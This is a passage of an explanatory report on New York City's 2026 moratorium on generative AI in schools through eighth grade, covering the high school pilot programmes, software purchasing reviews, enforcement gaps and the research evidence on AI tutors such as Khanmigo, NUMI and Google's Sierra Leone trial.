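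| Intel AI-Ready Schools | One period a week | One period a week for a semester, within the scheduled course |

The guidance's time limits for Brisk are inconsistent: it allows two sessions of 15 minutes, which make 30 minutes, but gives a total of 40. The press release allows sessions of up to 20 minutes, which do add up to 40, so perhaps someone shortened the sessions and forgot to change the total.

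The difference could be large for Playlab. A term usually contains more than one marking period (the stretch of weeks between report cards). In a school with three marking periods a term, the press release would allow six Playlab assignments per term, and the guidance would allow two.

Several limits in the press release are maximums, but the guidance describes its figures as "examples of expected dosage", which is closer to a forecast. At the press conference, Mamdani gave a firmer limit of 45 minutes a week for any student. The written figures are all within that limit, except that the Intel pilot, run exactly as described, would exceed it at a school with 50-minute periods.

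### How many students can take part

The city limits the pilots to 50,000 students, all in general education classes, and to five classes per high school. Each student may take part in only one pilot.

The press release describes the 50,000 students as about 5% of the public school student body, while Chalkbeat describes them as roughly 17% of high school students. Both figures are approximately right. The system has about 900,000 students, so the first share is closer to 5.6%. About 300,000 of them are in high school, and 50,000 is a sixth of that. The 17% figure is more informative because only high school students could be in a pilot.

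The pilots will probably enrol well under 50,000 students. If the five-class limit applies to all of a school's pilots together, as its wording suggests, a school with 30 students in each class could enrol 150. The city would need more than 330 schools enrolling that many to reach 50,000, and it has only a little over 400 high schools.

### Whether the pilots include chatbots

Mamdani said at the press conference that "none of these programs are chatbots," according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. A week later, Gould reported that some of them include chatbots to help with reading, math and grammar.

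The companies' own documentation shows that Gould is right. Brisk Teaching's *Types of Boost Student Activities* includes sample instructions for each activity, and those for the Tutor begin by describing the AI as "an interactive educational chatbot". In another activity, Character Chat, students talk with the AI while it plays a historical figure, such as Alfred Wegener, the scientist who proposed that continents drift. The department has not announced that it will switch these activities off for the pilot.

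MMUUSD's *Playlab.ai*, a Vermont school district's page for its teachers, recommends Playlab for building chatbots for students. Playlab's apps can run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude. Unless the department restricts the choice of models, Mamdani's promise to keep those two chatbots out of the pilots covers only the consumer apps, and students could be using much the same AI through Playlab.

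Quill fits the mayor's description, since it responds to students' writing and doesn't hold an open conversation. Edia is harder to classify because it is advertised as a tutor, but the advertising doesn't make clear whether students can type in their own questions. Whether the Intel pilot fits depends on what students decide to build, and some will almost certainly want to build a chatbot.

Mamdani's statement was wrong, but he may have meant something narrower, that no pilot gives students a general chatbot that will discuss anything. That distinction is real, because a teacher can confine a Brisk tutor to plate tectonics and read the conversations in Playlab afterwards, but can do neither when a student uses a personal ChatGPT account at home.

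### Why the line falls at ninth grade

Samuels said the city's responsibility to high school students is different because AI is increasingly part of the world and workforce they are about to enter. Mamdani made the same point by comparing AI to a kitchen stove.

Few people would dispute the comparison between a six-year-old and a 16-year-old, but it doesn't help explain why the policy should treat 13-year-olds differently from 14-year-olds. Neither Mamdani nor Samuels cited research at the announcement for drawing the line at ninth grade. Ninth grade is a convenient dividing line because many students change schools then and principals can apply the rule without checking birthdays.

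The comparison also overstates what the policy offers. Unless they are in a career programme, most high school students will get only two 45-minute talks about AI, which are not enough to teach them to use it.

Jean-Claude Brizard of Digital Promise objects to making children wait until high school. He told Klein that children of middle- and upper-income parents will learn to use AI anyway and that poor children "will be the ones who will suffer". He is probably right that access at home will be unequal, but he offered no evidence that an early start with AI gives a child a lasting advantage. His argument may fit the high school pilots better, since a student's chance of a place depends on whether the school applies.

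### Objections to the pilots

The AIM Coalition, which had wanted the ban to cover high schools too, called the pilots "dangerous". It told K-12 Dive in a statement that they would run in an unknown number of schools without clear product evaluations, learning objectives or an "opt-in/opt-out structure", making students "guinea pigs and unpaid beta testers". Around mid-October it was also running a petition, AIM for NYC's *Cancel the High School Pilots*, which argued that students shouldn't have to test AI "to line the pockets of billionaires".

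The coalition's best point is about consent. The department promises to notify families when a student takes part and to send them guidance, but it offers them no way to refuse. Whole classes join the pilots, so a student whose parents object would need a different assignment. The guidance does not entitle students to one, though the city could fix this with a one-page form.

The city has done a little better on learning objectives. Mamdani said each pilot would have defined goals, but the press release gives only a sentence on each product's purpose and no measurable goals. The department also published its selection criteria, which include passing the ERMA privacy review. The criteria also list tools for writing or math in which students do their own thinking, applications that show teachers how to make their own AI tools, and tools for project-based learning. They match the five chosen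 products so closely that they seem to describe those products rather than set a standard that others failed to meet. The ERMA review does not cover whether a product helps students learn, and the department was still developing a "limited evaluation plan" when it announced the pilots.

The accusation about billionaires fits the Intel pilot reasonably well. It fits the Quill and Playlab pilots less well, because both organizations are nonprofits and Quill is free to use.

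Kelly Clancy of Parents for AI Caution told Gould that the pilots were a "gift" to the technology industry and a way to hand teachers' work to AI. The department says the tools do not replace teachers, but its own explanation partly supports her. It describes a teacher working with one small group while the software gives the other students help that "a worksheet cannot provide". Without the software, some of that help would have to come from the teacher. The description is also hard to reconcile with the promise of direct supervision, since a teacher busy with six students cannot closely watch the other twenty.

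Julie Samuels, president of Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, welcomed high school students' access to AI tools for career readiness and recommended expanding it "beyond one hour per week in the future". It is unclear what the one hour refers to, because no pilot allows that much and career courses have no weekly limit. Samuels also wants younger students to have age-appropriate learning about AI. Tech:NYC's members would gain from wider use of AI in schools, and Samuels sits on the advisory group that will recommend what happens next.

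Erin Mote of InnovateEDU dislikes the city's screen limits but is more hopeful about the pilots. She told K-12 Dive that the pilots could show whether the tools improve results for the city's students.

Chancellor Samuels anticipated both complaints at the press conference. He said he understood people who wanted AI to move faster in schools and people who wanted none, but that neither approach would serve students well. This describes the compromise more than it defends it. He made a better argument when a reporter asked about cheating, saying that students were already using AI in city schools last year and that the new policy limits it. That is true for high schools, because a pilot with a weekly limit is much stricter than the March guidance, but the argument doesn't address the objection of parents who want to say no.

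### Which schools have joined

On 9 September, the day before classes began, Gould reported that the city was still working out which high schools would run the pilots and how students would join them. Any high school may apply for any of the five pilots, and the department decides case by case. Under the guidance, schools apply, although Kumar and colleagues wrote that students do. In its announcement, Quill invited interested schools to get in touch.

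Students tried the programs at the Brooklyn STEAM Center, the career-training school where Mamdani announced the policy. Assembly Member Jo Anne Simon met about four teams and said the students wanted to think critically and did not want AI to give them the answer. This was a demonstration for visiting politicians and doesn't show that the school has joined a pilot.

The department does not appear to have published a list of participating schools or a start date since then. The October petition does not show whether any pilot was running, because campaigners can ask a mayor to cancel a pilot that hasn't started. If the Intel projects start only in the spring semester, students will still be working on them when the advisory group reports in April.

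## How the rules are enforced

The city controls what schools buy much more tightly than what students do in class. A principal who wants new software must now get it through several reviews. A teacher who lets seventh-graders use a chatbot breaks the policy, but no official has named a penalty or explained how the city would find out.

### How a school buys software

Principals can make small purchases directly from a company, according to Chalkbeat, but bigger orders normally have to go to companies that hold citywide contracts with the department. Suppose a middle school wants a math program that costs $6,000 a year. The purchase goes roughly like this:

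1. The principal searches FAMIS, the department's online purchasing system. Its catalogue lists goods at prices the department has already agreed with suppliers, and schools can order those directly.
2. If the program isn't in the catalogue, the school follows separate rules for outside vendors, and the superintendent's staff must approve the purchase.
3. The program must pass ERMA, the privacy and security review, before any student uses it.
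4. Since September, the department's IT, legal and contracts teams also review every new request for educational technology under $25,000.

The last step closes a gap in oversight. The Special Commissioner of Investigation (2026), who investigates misconduct in the city's schools, reported that the central contracts office did not oversee purchases under $25,000 from vendors without a department contract.

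The new review step will probably be slow. Lindsey Oates, the deputy chancellor in charge of finance, warned principals that the reviews would "take some time". If each of the city's 1,600 schools made only five small software requests a year, the three teams would have 8,000 to review, or more than 40 every school day.

The Panel for Educational Policy, which was due to vote on the AI high school in April, also votes publicly on large contracts, and it has become more reluctant to approve them. In October 2025 it voted down products from three AI vendors, but they were back on its agenda two months later, according to NYC Public School Parents (2025). In August 2026 it rejected a $1.65 million Oracle contract for the department's personnel systems, and Chalkbeat attributed the rejection to skepticism about data privacy and AI spending. Students don't use personnel software, so that vote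 is better evidence of the panel's attitude than of safety in class.

### The purchasing freeze

The department introduced the extra review on 2 September, when it lifted the broader freeze on software purchases that Samuels had requested in July. He had exempted software that schools needed for "mandated services or school opening needs", according to Chalkbeat. Electronic gradebooks seem to fit that exemption, but some schools still couldn't renew theirs in late August.

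The freeze affected old software as well as new because schools often have to submit a new purchase order every year for programs they already use. One Manhattan principal complained in July that the school had already set its budget and chosen its programs for the year. Two weeks before classes started, a Chalkbeat newsletter quoted another school leader who called the uncertainty "a huge pain". These complaints are fairly good evidence that the freeze worked, since administrators apparently couldn't get around it.

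### What the reviews leave out

To pass ERMA, a vendor must sign an agreement on handling student information, explain what data it collects and how it protects that data, and meet recognized security standards. New York City Public Schools acknowledges that the review doesn't cover algorithmic bias (software working worse for some groups of students), effects on equity, or whether a program teaches well. A reading program that misheard children with Spanish accents could still pass if it met the privacy and security requirements.

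Some critics also doubt the privacy check. In April the Parent Coalition for Student Privacy, an advocacy group, called the vetting "a series of boxes which vendors are merely asked to check off", in a critique that BetaNYC quotes. The department has since added its extra review of small purchases but has not described what the three teams look for.

At the press conference, Mamdani said that new purchases would have to meet "a rigorous set of criteria" on privacy, efficacy and benefit to students, according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. But ERMA does not test efficacy, and IT, legal and contracts staff are not the obvious people to judge it. The mayor was probably describing a review that the city wants but does not have.

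In a press release, the NYC Mayor's Office promises an "exhaustive review" of every technology tool in the schools. The city will bar any tool whose functionality is not "mission-critical to learning". The criteria include ethics, the vendor's accountability for safety and transparency, evidence that the tool helps students learn, and feedback from users. The release gives no deadline and does not define "mission-critical". The department's guidance doesn't mention this test and says only that the department is "committed to building expanded evaluation capacity".

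Read literally, the test would remove a lot of harmless software, such as electronic gradebooks and digital hall passes, because it isn't mission-critical to learning. Officials presumably don't mean to ban these tools. But reading and math programs raise the same problem, because children learned both subjects before any of these products existed. Nearly all of these programs could pass or fail, depending on how strict the reviewer is.

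Also in September, the city announced an overhaul of the school purchasing system. The NYC Mayor's Office (2026) promised training for every employee who can make purchases and a replacement for contract software that hasn't been meaningfully updated in more than 20 years. Oates's division will oversee purchases by both schools and the central office. The announcement is mostly about saving money and doesn't mention AI, but putting all purchases under one division could make it easier to find out what schools own.

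### When a class breaks the rules

If a seventh-grade teacher has her students open a free chatbot on their school laptops to plan an essay, the purchasing controls don't help, because nobody has bought anything. The teacher is still breaking the ERMA rule, which covers any tool that students use, but that rule doesn't by itself stop the website from opening. New York City Public Schools' *2025-2026 DIIT Updates FDOS*, a set of notices from the department's technology staff, already told schools to use only ERMA-approved software.

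At the press conference, a reporter asked whether students who used AI would face "some sort of punishment". Mamdani didn't say yes or no. He said implementation would begin with principals, superintendents and teachers. He recalled how teachers had dealt with Google Books and Turnitin when he was at school, then turned to the purchasing rules. Another reporter asked whether anything would hold teachers accountable for what they used in class. Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to be "abiding by this".

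A principal can presumably discipline a teacher who ignores the policy, as with any other department rule. But the guidance sets no penalty and includes no instructions for principals to check classrooms or report breaches.

The teacher is usually best placed to notice a breach, but in this example the teacher is the one breaking the rule. A principal might walk in while the chatbot is in use, or a child might mention it at home. Filtering software like that in Los Angeles would probably block the chatbot before the class could use it. BetaNYC lists ChatGPT, Claude and similar services as blocked in every grade, but the city's press release and guidance don't mention a filter on school devices.

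A parent who thinks a lesson broke the policy has few options. The department tells families to ask the principal which AI tools a school uses. Two of the bodies it suggests for complaints are the School Leadership Team (a committee of parents and staff) and the Community Education Council (a parent body for each district). Both can put pressure on a principal, but the guidance doesn't give them the power to decide whether a product breaks the policy. It also sets no deadline for a reply and provides no appeal. BetaNYC points out that there is no directory of what each school uses, so a parent may not know there is anything to complain about.

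Teachers can look up a program on the department's Ed Tech Portal, which parents can't log in to. But the portal shows only that a tool has been approved, and ERMA approval concerns privacy and security. A chatbot the department has cleared for lesson planning might therefore look acceptable for students too, unless its entry also shows who may use it.

### Mulgrew's objection and the demand on vendors

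Michael Mulgrew, president of the United Federation of Teachers, the city's teachers' union, thinks the policy leaves too much of the work of checking software to schools. In a statement quoted by Gould, he said the city should "start at the source" instead of expecting educators to "figure out after the fact" whether their software complies. In an earlier television interview reported by Taitt, he argued that schools should avoid new products until someone had properly vetted them, and complained that teachers and principals still lacked clear guidance weeks before the start of the school year.

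Mulgrew is right about this, though he has an interest in keeping blame away from his members and, as Chalkbeat notes, has recently clashed with Mamdani on other issues. A teacher usually can't see whether a hint on the screen came from a generative model, and the department did not publish its list of flagged products when it announced the ban. When a reporter asked why the union was absent from the announcement, Mamdani mentioned a statement of support from Randi Weingarten, who leads the national union, but her support doesn't answer Mulgrew's question about who checks the software.

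Samuels has demanded that vendors tell the department about updates, including what a new AI feature does and what information it collects. This is closer to what Mulgrew wants, because a company, unlike a teacher, knows what it has changed. But Samuels made the demand in a radio interview, so it isn't binding. A clause in each contract could bind the companies if it required notice before a new AI feature reached students and let the city cancel when a company failed to give that notice. The city has not announced such a clause.

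### Homework and cheating

The moratorium doesn't stop children from using chatbots at home. According to Gould, education officials have said that when a student hands in a chatbot's work as their own, schools should treat it like plagiarism, with consequences that range from a meeting with the student's parents to suspension. But officials have named no consequence for an adult who runs a banned program in class.

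Plagiarism is a better guide to punishing AI use than to proving it. When a student copies from a book or website, the teacher can compare the essay with the original, and programs like Turnitin find matches automatically. A chatbot writes a new text each time, so there is usually no original to find. Teachers told Gothamist that AI use for homework was widespread but hard to prove. Some added that the department had not made clear how to discipline students even when teachers had proof.

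A reporter asked at the announcement whether the city could give teachers tools to spot AI writing. Samuels said the department would continue to support teachers and stressed conversations with parents. He has also promised to work with schools on clearer "detection mechanisms" but hasn't said whether he means software, advice to teachers or something else.

If he means software, its mistakes will matter a lot. For example, a program might catch 80% of AI-written essays and wrongly flag 5% of honest ones. If 30 of a teacher's 120 students used a chatbot, the program would correctly flag 24 essays and wrongly flag four or five, so about one flagged student in six would be innocent. If only six students used a chatbot, it would correctly flag about five and wrongly flag five or six, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent.

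A flag from AI-detection software would be enough reason to talk to a student, but not nearly enough to suspend one. A teacher can get better evidence by looking at earlier drafts or asking the student to explain the argument. Having students write in class avoids the problem, and writing by hand uses none of their recommended screen time.

### The missing inventory

The education department can't easily enforce a ban on software it doesn't know about. On 24 June the City Council's education and technology committees held a joint hearing on how AI products are vetted, data breaches and vendor contracts, according to Govly's meeting summary, *Committee on Education and Technology* (2026). Department officials struggled to tell members how many schools used AI products, or which ones. Chalkbeat reported that schools make most of these purchases themselves and that the department doesn't always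 track them.

After the hearing, the department surveyed schools about their software. It has not released the results, so outsiders can't tell how many schools answered or whether the survey found more AI products than the 38 that were flagged.

Despite the non-disclosure agreements that the department cited in the spring, some of its AI products were public. BetaNYC found seven, from vendors such as Microsoft, in a public city report for 2025. Local Law 35 of 2022 requires every city agency to report its algorithmic tools each year. The department could evidently name some products, but seven is far short of the 38 it later flagged, let alone a full inventory.

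Gemini and other AI products reached schools without a principal buying them. The 29 Council members who called for a pause in June complained in a letter that officials had recently put "dozens of new AI products" on TeachHub, the staff website (Class Size Matters, *AI Moratorium Sign On Letter*, 2026). A record of purchases could miss products like these, although the central office should know what it has put on its own website.

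Two New York City Council bills would force the department to publish more: *Annual reporting on algorithmic tools approved for use in schools* (2026) and *Quarterly reporting on data breaches of algorithmic tools in schools* (2026). One legislative tracker lists Eric Dinowitz, who chairs the education committee, as the sponsor of both. Another lists Virginia Maloney as lead sponsor of the first and Amanda Farías as lead sponsor of the second, with Dinowitz as a co-sponsor.

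| Bill | How often | What the chancellor would have to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Int. 959 | Every year | Each approved tool, its purpose and cost, whether students may use it, how widely schools have adopted it, and whether anyone has assessed it for bias, accuracy and privacy |
| Int. 960 | Every quarter | Each data breach, what information it exposed, how many people it affected, and whether the department suspended the tool |

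The committees heard both bills on 24 June and put off a vote. The Council formally introduced them six days later, and in July they were still with the education committee. New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 959* (2026) would help enforcement the most, because parents could look up whether students may use a tool. But it covers only tools that the chancellor has approved, so the free chatbot in the seventh-grade class would not appear. An annual report could also miss features that vendors add after its publication. New York City Council's *NYC Council Introduction 960* (2026) also requires the date of each tool's most recent privacy audit, which would show whether anyone had checked a product again after its approval.

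State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli has criticized both the department and the city. In April, his auditors found that the department's data policy did not cover "certain fundamental areas" of privacy and security, according to the American Economic Liberties Project's *Economic Liberties Urges Mamdani, NYC Public Schools to Place Moratorium* (2026), a press release from a group that campaigns against corporate power. The auditors also recommended a full inventory of the apps that individual schools use, Hoodline (2026) reported. Such an inventory would have allowed officials to answer the Council's questions in June.

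DiNapoli's second report, on 27 August, six days before the city announced its school ban, was about AI in city agencies generally. It followed up a 2023 audit of four agencies, including the Education Department, as the research blog beSpacific noted at the time. The city had made progress since then but still had no complete inventory of its AI tools, according to City & State New York (2026). BetaNYC adds that the comptroller found no consistent standards and no formal way for the public to raise a concern. These findings suggest that the schools' problem is part of a wider one, though they don't measure how much AI is in classrooms.

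### Enforcement since September

So far, enforcement has mainly affected companies and outside programmes. The department has pressed vendors to switch off AI features, with mixed results, and Chalkbeat wrote in October that the companies' confusion raised doubts about how officials had vetted the products. No penalty against a teacher or school under the policy appears to have become public. This could mean that schools are complying or that nobody is checking whether they are.

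The best-documented case involves the CUNY Reading Fellows programme, which trains human tutors to help struggling readers from kindergarten through second grade. About 30% of the 1,600 children it taught last school year met their tutor by video because the tutor couldn't easily travel to the school. A child on a video call is using an individual device, which the policy prohibits at that age.

In September a department spokesperson said that the programme created by Katie Pace Miles, a Brooklyn College professor, could not offer virtual tutoring. Officials reversed that decision in early October after a reporter asked about the disruption, according to *NYC's classroom device ban already has its first exception* (Zimmerman, 2026). Miles said the department had "wisely made an exemption".

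The first answer was a defensible reading of the rule. The guidance exempts remote instruction days, when children learn from outside school, but doesn't mention remote tutors for children sitting in a classroom. The answer also worked against the policy's aim of protecting human contact, because some of these children would realistically have had no tutor without the remote one. The department corrected the mistake before most of the tutoring would have begun, as the programme usually starts in October. A smaller programme with the same problem might not have a reporter to raise it with the department, and the guidance doesn't explain how to request an exception.

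## The officials' argument about learning, and the evidence for it

The main reason officials gave for the ban is that generative AI gets in the way of learning. Pieced together from the press conference and the department's website, their argument has four premises:

1. Children learn by working through difficulty.
2. Generative AI lets them skip the difficulty.
3. Young children need teachers and classmates.
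4. No independent study shows that AI helps students before high school.

Samuels gave the first two. He described a first-grader sounding out a word and an eighth-grader learning to solve for *x*, and said that this struggle "isn't a flaw in the system", according to the NYC Mayor's Office transcript. New York City Public Schools gave the third in its guidance, writing that generative AI in the younger grades "can interfere with human interaction and hands-on learning". Mamdani added the fourth.

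The first three premises could all be true without justifying a ban, because a good AI tutor might make children think harder and give their teacher more time for them. The fourth premise addresses that possibility, because if no independent researcher has found a benefit, the city gives up little by waiting a year.

### Whether struggle helps children learn

Research on practice and memory supports the first premise fairly well. Students learn more when they recall facts, explain their reasoning and work through their own errors than when they read a finished solution. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this research and adds the condition that students need enough support to keep them from giving up or guessing repeatedly.

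Age matters too. In 2021 Tanmay Sinha and Manu Kapur reviewed studies of "productive failure", in which students attempt a problem before being taught the method. This generally worked better than teaching the method first, but the results for second- to fifth-graders suggested the opposite. Young children still need practice, but they seem to do better if an adult shows them how first. Samuels's first-grader has presumably been taught some letter sounds before she tries the word.

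Withholding the answer doesn't always help older students either. A November 2026 review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University describes a trial with 199 American college students who got feedback from GPT-5. Students who immediately received the correct answer and an explanation scored higher on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints.

The first premise is sound as a general rule, then, but it doesn't tell a school how much help is too much.

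### Whether AI lets students skip the work

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran the best-known test of the second premise, with about 1,000 high school students in Türkiye. Over four 90-minute sessions, one group practised math with an ordinary chatbot running GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. A second group used a version that gave hints instead of answers, based on guidance from teachers, and a third group had no AI. The ordinary chatbot raised students' practice grades, but on a later exam without it, they scored 17% lower than the group that had no AI. The hint version mostly avoided this harm but did not clearly improve exam scores.

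GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer models make fewer math errors. That helps both students who want an explanation and students who want to copy, so the danger probably remains. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found the same pattern more widely in its 2026 Digital Education Outlook. Students often produce better work with AI, but the gains tend to disappear or even reverse when they work without it, according to *AI is in nearly every classroom*, an article on Stanford's website.

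Another study in the Stanford review looked at what students did when nobody had given them a chatbot for class. Rismanchian and colleagues analysed 3.2 million interactions on ALEKS, a math practice program, by American students from fifth grade through college. After ChatGPT came out, older students began to spend less time on word problems, which they could paste into a chatbot, than on graph problems, which they could not. On later supervised questions, their odds of answering the word problems correctly fell by about 25% compared with the graph problems. For a student with a 75% chance of getting a word problem right, that would mean a drop to about 69%.

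This is good evidence that students use AI to avoid work, though the researchers inferred the chatbot use from timing. It is weaker evidence for New York's policy, because most of the students were older than those the moratorium covers. They were also apparently using a chatbot on their own, which a rule about school software can't prevent at home.

An AI tutor can also be designed to make students do more work. Oreopoulos and colleagues tested one called NUMI on middle school students in Tennessee. When a student made a mistake, NUMI led the student through the solution step by step, while students without the AI saw a worked solution. Some students had to get three answers in a row right before moving on. In that group, those with the AI were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next question right after a mistake. They also took almost three minutes longer to reach their next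 correct answer. FutureEd, which summarizes education research, concluded that students may learn more when AI slows them down.

The second premise is therefore true of a chatbot that gives students answers, but not of all AI tutors. The moratorium bars both through eighth grade.

### Whether AI takes the place of teachers and classmates

The best evidence for the third premise is how well human tutoring works. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) cites an average gain of about 0.3 standard deviations across randomized trials of tutoring, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd. Few things that schools try work as well. The best programmes often cost several thousand dollars per student a year, compared with about $15 for the AI tutor that Oreopoulos and Low studied.

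Whether AI reduces the time children spend with teachers depends on how a school uses it. In the Sierra Leone trial described in *Teaching with Gemini* (LearnLM Team, Google and Fab AI, 2026), the teacher introduced each lesson, students worked with the chatbot in pairs, and the whole class then discussed what they had learned. A child who spent half an hour wearing headphones and talking to an AI tutor would have much less contact with the teacher and classmates.

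The effect on learning also depends on what the child would otherwise be doing. The department defends its high school pilots by arguing that software is better than a worksheet while the teacher is busy with a small group. That argument would apply equally to a fifth-grade class.

The policy lets teachers plan lessons with AI, a use that harmed students in one trial. Sungu and colleagues gave teachers in Türkiye a chatbot for lesson planning and similar tasks, in a trial with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12. Their students became less motivated and less confident, although nobody had told them about the AI. Average exam scores didn't change, but scores fell among students of the weaker teachers. Walker and colleagues report that the teachers mostly used the chatbot to produce materials and accepted them with little revision. This is a single trial in another country, but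 it found harm in grades where New York bars students themselves from using AI.

### The mayor's claim about studies

Mamdani said he had "yet to see a study" showing that AI benefits elementary and middle school students, except for research sponsored by companies that stand to profit. Later in the press conference he made a weaker claim, that companies sponsor such studies "so often". That is hard to test without counting studies, but a single counterexample would refute his first claim, at least once he had seen it. The counterexample would have to be an independent trial of generative AI in these grades that measured a gain in learning.

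Four sets of results from middle school come closest. Oreopoulos and Low tested Khan Academy, a free site for lessons and practice, together with its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The other results come from the NUMI trial, Google's trial in Sierra Leone, and two studies of Coursemojo in a review by Walker and colleagues. Coursemojo is an AI program for reading and writing. The table also includes the Turkish high school trial for comparison.

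| Study | Grades | Design | Students | Result | Who paid or ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oreopoulos and Low, Khanmigo | 6 to 8 | Randomized by grade in 18 Tennessee schools, two years | About 2,500 | Up 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year | Foundation and research grants |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues, NUMI | 6 to 8 | Randomized by student, one class period | More than 6,000 | Up 3 points on one practised question, no clear gain overall | Foundation and research grants |
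| *Teaching with Gemini* | 7 and 8, aged 13 or older | Randomized by classroom, eight weeks | 1,763 | Up 0.26 standard deviations | Google, with Fab AI |
| Coursemojo, two studies | 6 | Comparison groups, not randomized | 2,045 and 2,771 | Up about 8 and 10.5 points on state tests | Not given in the review |
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT-4 | High school | Randomized, four sessions | About 1,000 | Down 17% on an exam after using the ordinary chatbot | Not given in the review |

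### The Khanmigo trial

The Khanmigo trial appears to contradict the mayor, because it covered middle school, Khanmigo is generative AI, and math scores rose. Its funders were the Smith Richardson Foundation, two Canadian research councils and J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. Khan Academy, a nonprofit, advised on the platform and supplied data. Its founder, Sal Khan, wrote in *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy* that the organization had no part in designing or running the study.

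The students were behind in math and already attended small remedial groups every day. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving them the answers. The other grades continued their usual sessions. Students in the chosen grades gained about 1.3 percentile ranks more per term on a national math test than students in the other grades.

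Those students got both a structured set of exercises and a chatbot, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbot helped. They practised for about half an hour a week, and their gain per hour was close to what earlier research had found for Khan Academy without AI. In most of the schools, the comparison grades used other math software, so the trial doesn't compare otherwise identical lessons with and without AI.

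Students also made little use of the chatbot. In the second year, 96% tried it at least once, but the typical student sent it a message on only a third of the days they practised, and in 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most of the others were bare answers, clicks on suggested prompts, or replies like "idk". Some were off-topic requests.

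Khan prefers a larger figure from the paper, 0.14 standard deviations, which is the estimated effect of taking part for a full year once the programme was running well. That figure is reasonable for a school deciding whether to buy the whole package, but it doesn't separate the effect of the chatbot from that of the exercises. The researchers attribute the gains mainly to the structured practice.

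### The NUMI trial

The NUMI trial separates the effect of an AI tutor from the effect of the other learning materials. All the students had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions, and a randomly chosen half also had the AI tutor. They used the software for one class period in March 2026 and took a four-question test about a week later.

Overall, the AI made no clear difference to test results. Among students who had to get three answers in a row right, 40.2% of those with the AI correctly answered the question on the first skill they had practised, compared with 37.0% of those without it. If the AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large about 6.5% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure below 5%. The AI made almost no difference on the matching question about a topic the students hadn't practised, as one would expect if the AI had taught them something.

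This study comes closest to being a counterexample, but it is not quite one. It covered only one class period, which is very little teaching, and its four-question test could measure learning only roughly. It had the same funders as the Khanmigo trial, so no company stood to profit, but the researchers were testing software their own team had built.

In *AI Tutoring After Mistakes*, Oreopoulos (2026) has registered a much better test, a yearlong trial of NUMI in middle school remedial classes. The AI will appear only after a student makes a mistake. The researchers will test what students remember, without the AI's help, three to five school weeks after practising, and will measure their progress on the district's regular math test. A clear gain there would refute the mayor's claim for middle school.

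### Google's trial in Sierra Leone

The largest gain in the table comes from the kind of study that Mamdani ruled out. Google announced the results on 9 June in the post *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). In the trial's 12 schools, half of the math classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature for about half of their lessons. The gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 60th.

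Google's involvement is a reason for caution, but the study was carefully designed. The researchers published their plan before they started, and an outside organization, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote and ran the tests. Teachers in both groups got the same training. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly twice the estimate. Walker and colleagues list a sample of 1,423, so about a fifth of the students who enrolled seem to be missing from the results.

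The bigger problem is that the finding may not fully apply to New York. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, so a chatbot may add more there than it would in Brooklyn. All the students were at least 13, the age of the oldest children under New York's moratorium, so the trial provides no evidence about younger children.

### Coursemojo, and how well the claim holds for middle school

The mayor's staff should look most closely at the two Coursemojo studies, which took place in American sixth grades and found gains in reading and writing on state tests. The studies compared classes that used the program with classes that didn't, but the classes weren't assigned at random, so schools or teachers that chose it may have differed in other ways. In one of the studies, a second reading test showed no significant difference. Mamdani's exception covers the research if the company paid for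 it. Otherwise, the findings weaken his claim, though a randomized trial would be more convincing.

His claim was therefore only just defensible for middle school in September 2026. It depends on not crediting Khanmigo with the Tennessee gains and on the NUMI result having fallen slightly short of the usual standard. He could accurately have said that there was "no clear independent evidence yet," but that would have been a weaker reason for a ban.

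### The younger grades, and tutors that listen

For elementary school, the claim holds mostly because few people have studied the question. Walker and colleagues found 42 studies of AI for students that met their standard, and none was confined to kindergarten through fifth grade. Chris Agnew, one of the reviewers, said in the Getting Down to Facts interview *Chris Agnew on AI and the Future of Schooling* that there was very little research on AI in early childhood or preschool. The *Elementary (PK5)* page of Stanford's AI Hub for Education lists 405 papers, but most research on AI in schools doesn't measure its effect on learning. The list keeps growing, and a large randomized trial in rural China was added in December.

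The existing results for young children are not very encouraging. Oreopoulos and Low describe a 2026 study by Robinson and colleagues of a literacy program in American elementary schools. Students used the program for only minutes a week, even with time set aside for it. Human tutors got them to use it more, but the students' achievement didn't rise. LA School Report describes a Stanford study from June that may be the same research. Students in that study averaged about two minutes a week with an AI tutor in one district and five in another, though they were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions.

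A trial in Ghana looks more promising. Oreopoulos and Low report that third to ninth graders in 11 schools gained about 0.36 standard deviations after using Rori, a math tutor on WhatsApp, twice a week. But the students used it in addition to their normal lessons, so the extra hour of math each week could explain much of the gain.

Mamdani also said "AI" rather than "generative AI", and the department's definition of AI includes software that only recognizes patterns. In that broader sense his claim is probably wrong. In 2003 Jack Mostow and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University published a trial of tutoring software that listened to children read aloud. Of the roughly 130 second- and third-graders in the trial, some used the software, some had a human tutor and the rest stayed in ordinary lessons. Third-graders who used the software improved more in understanding words than those in ordinary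 lessons, but human tutors were better at teaching children to sound out unfamiliar words.

The researchers had built that tutor themselves, though at a university, and long before generative AI. The result makes it plausible that Amira, the tutor's commercial descendant, which the city has barred, helps some children. But Amira has changed too much since then for the result to show that it does. None of the 52 studies in the Stanford review is about Amira, partly because the latest update excludes tools that aren't generative. Baltimore County once credited Amira with higher test scores, but it had no comparison group to show what the children would have scored without it.

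The best support for AI in the early grades therefore comes from listening software of a kind that the city's written policy doesn't ban.

### The report the city recommends

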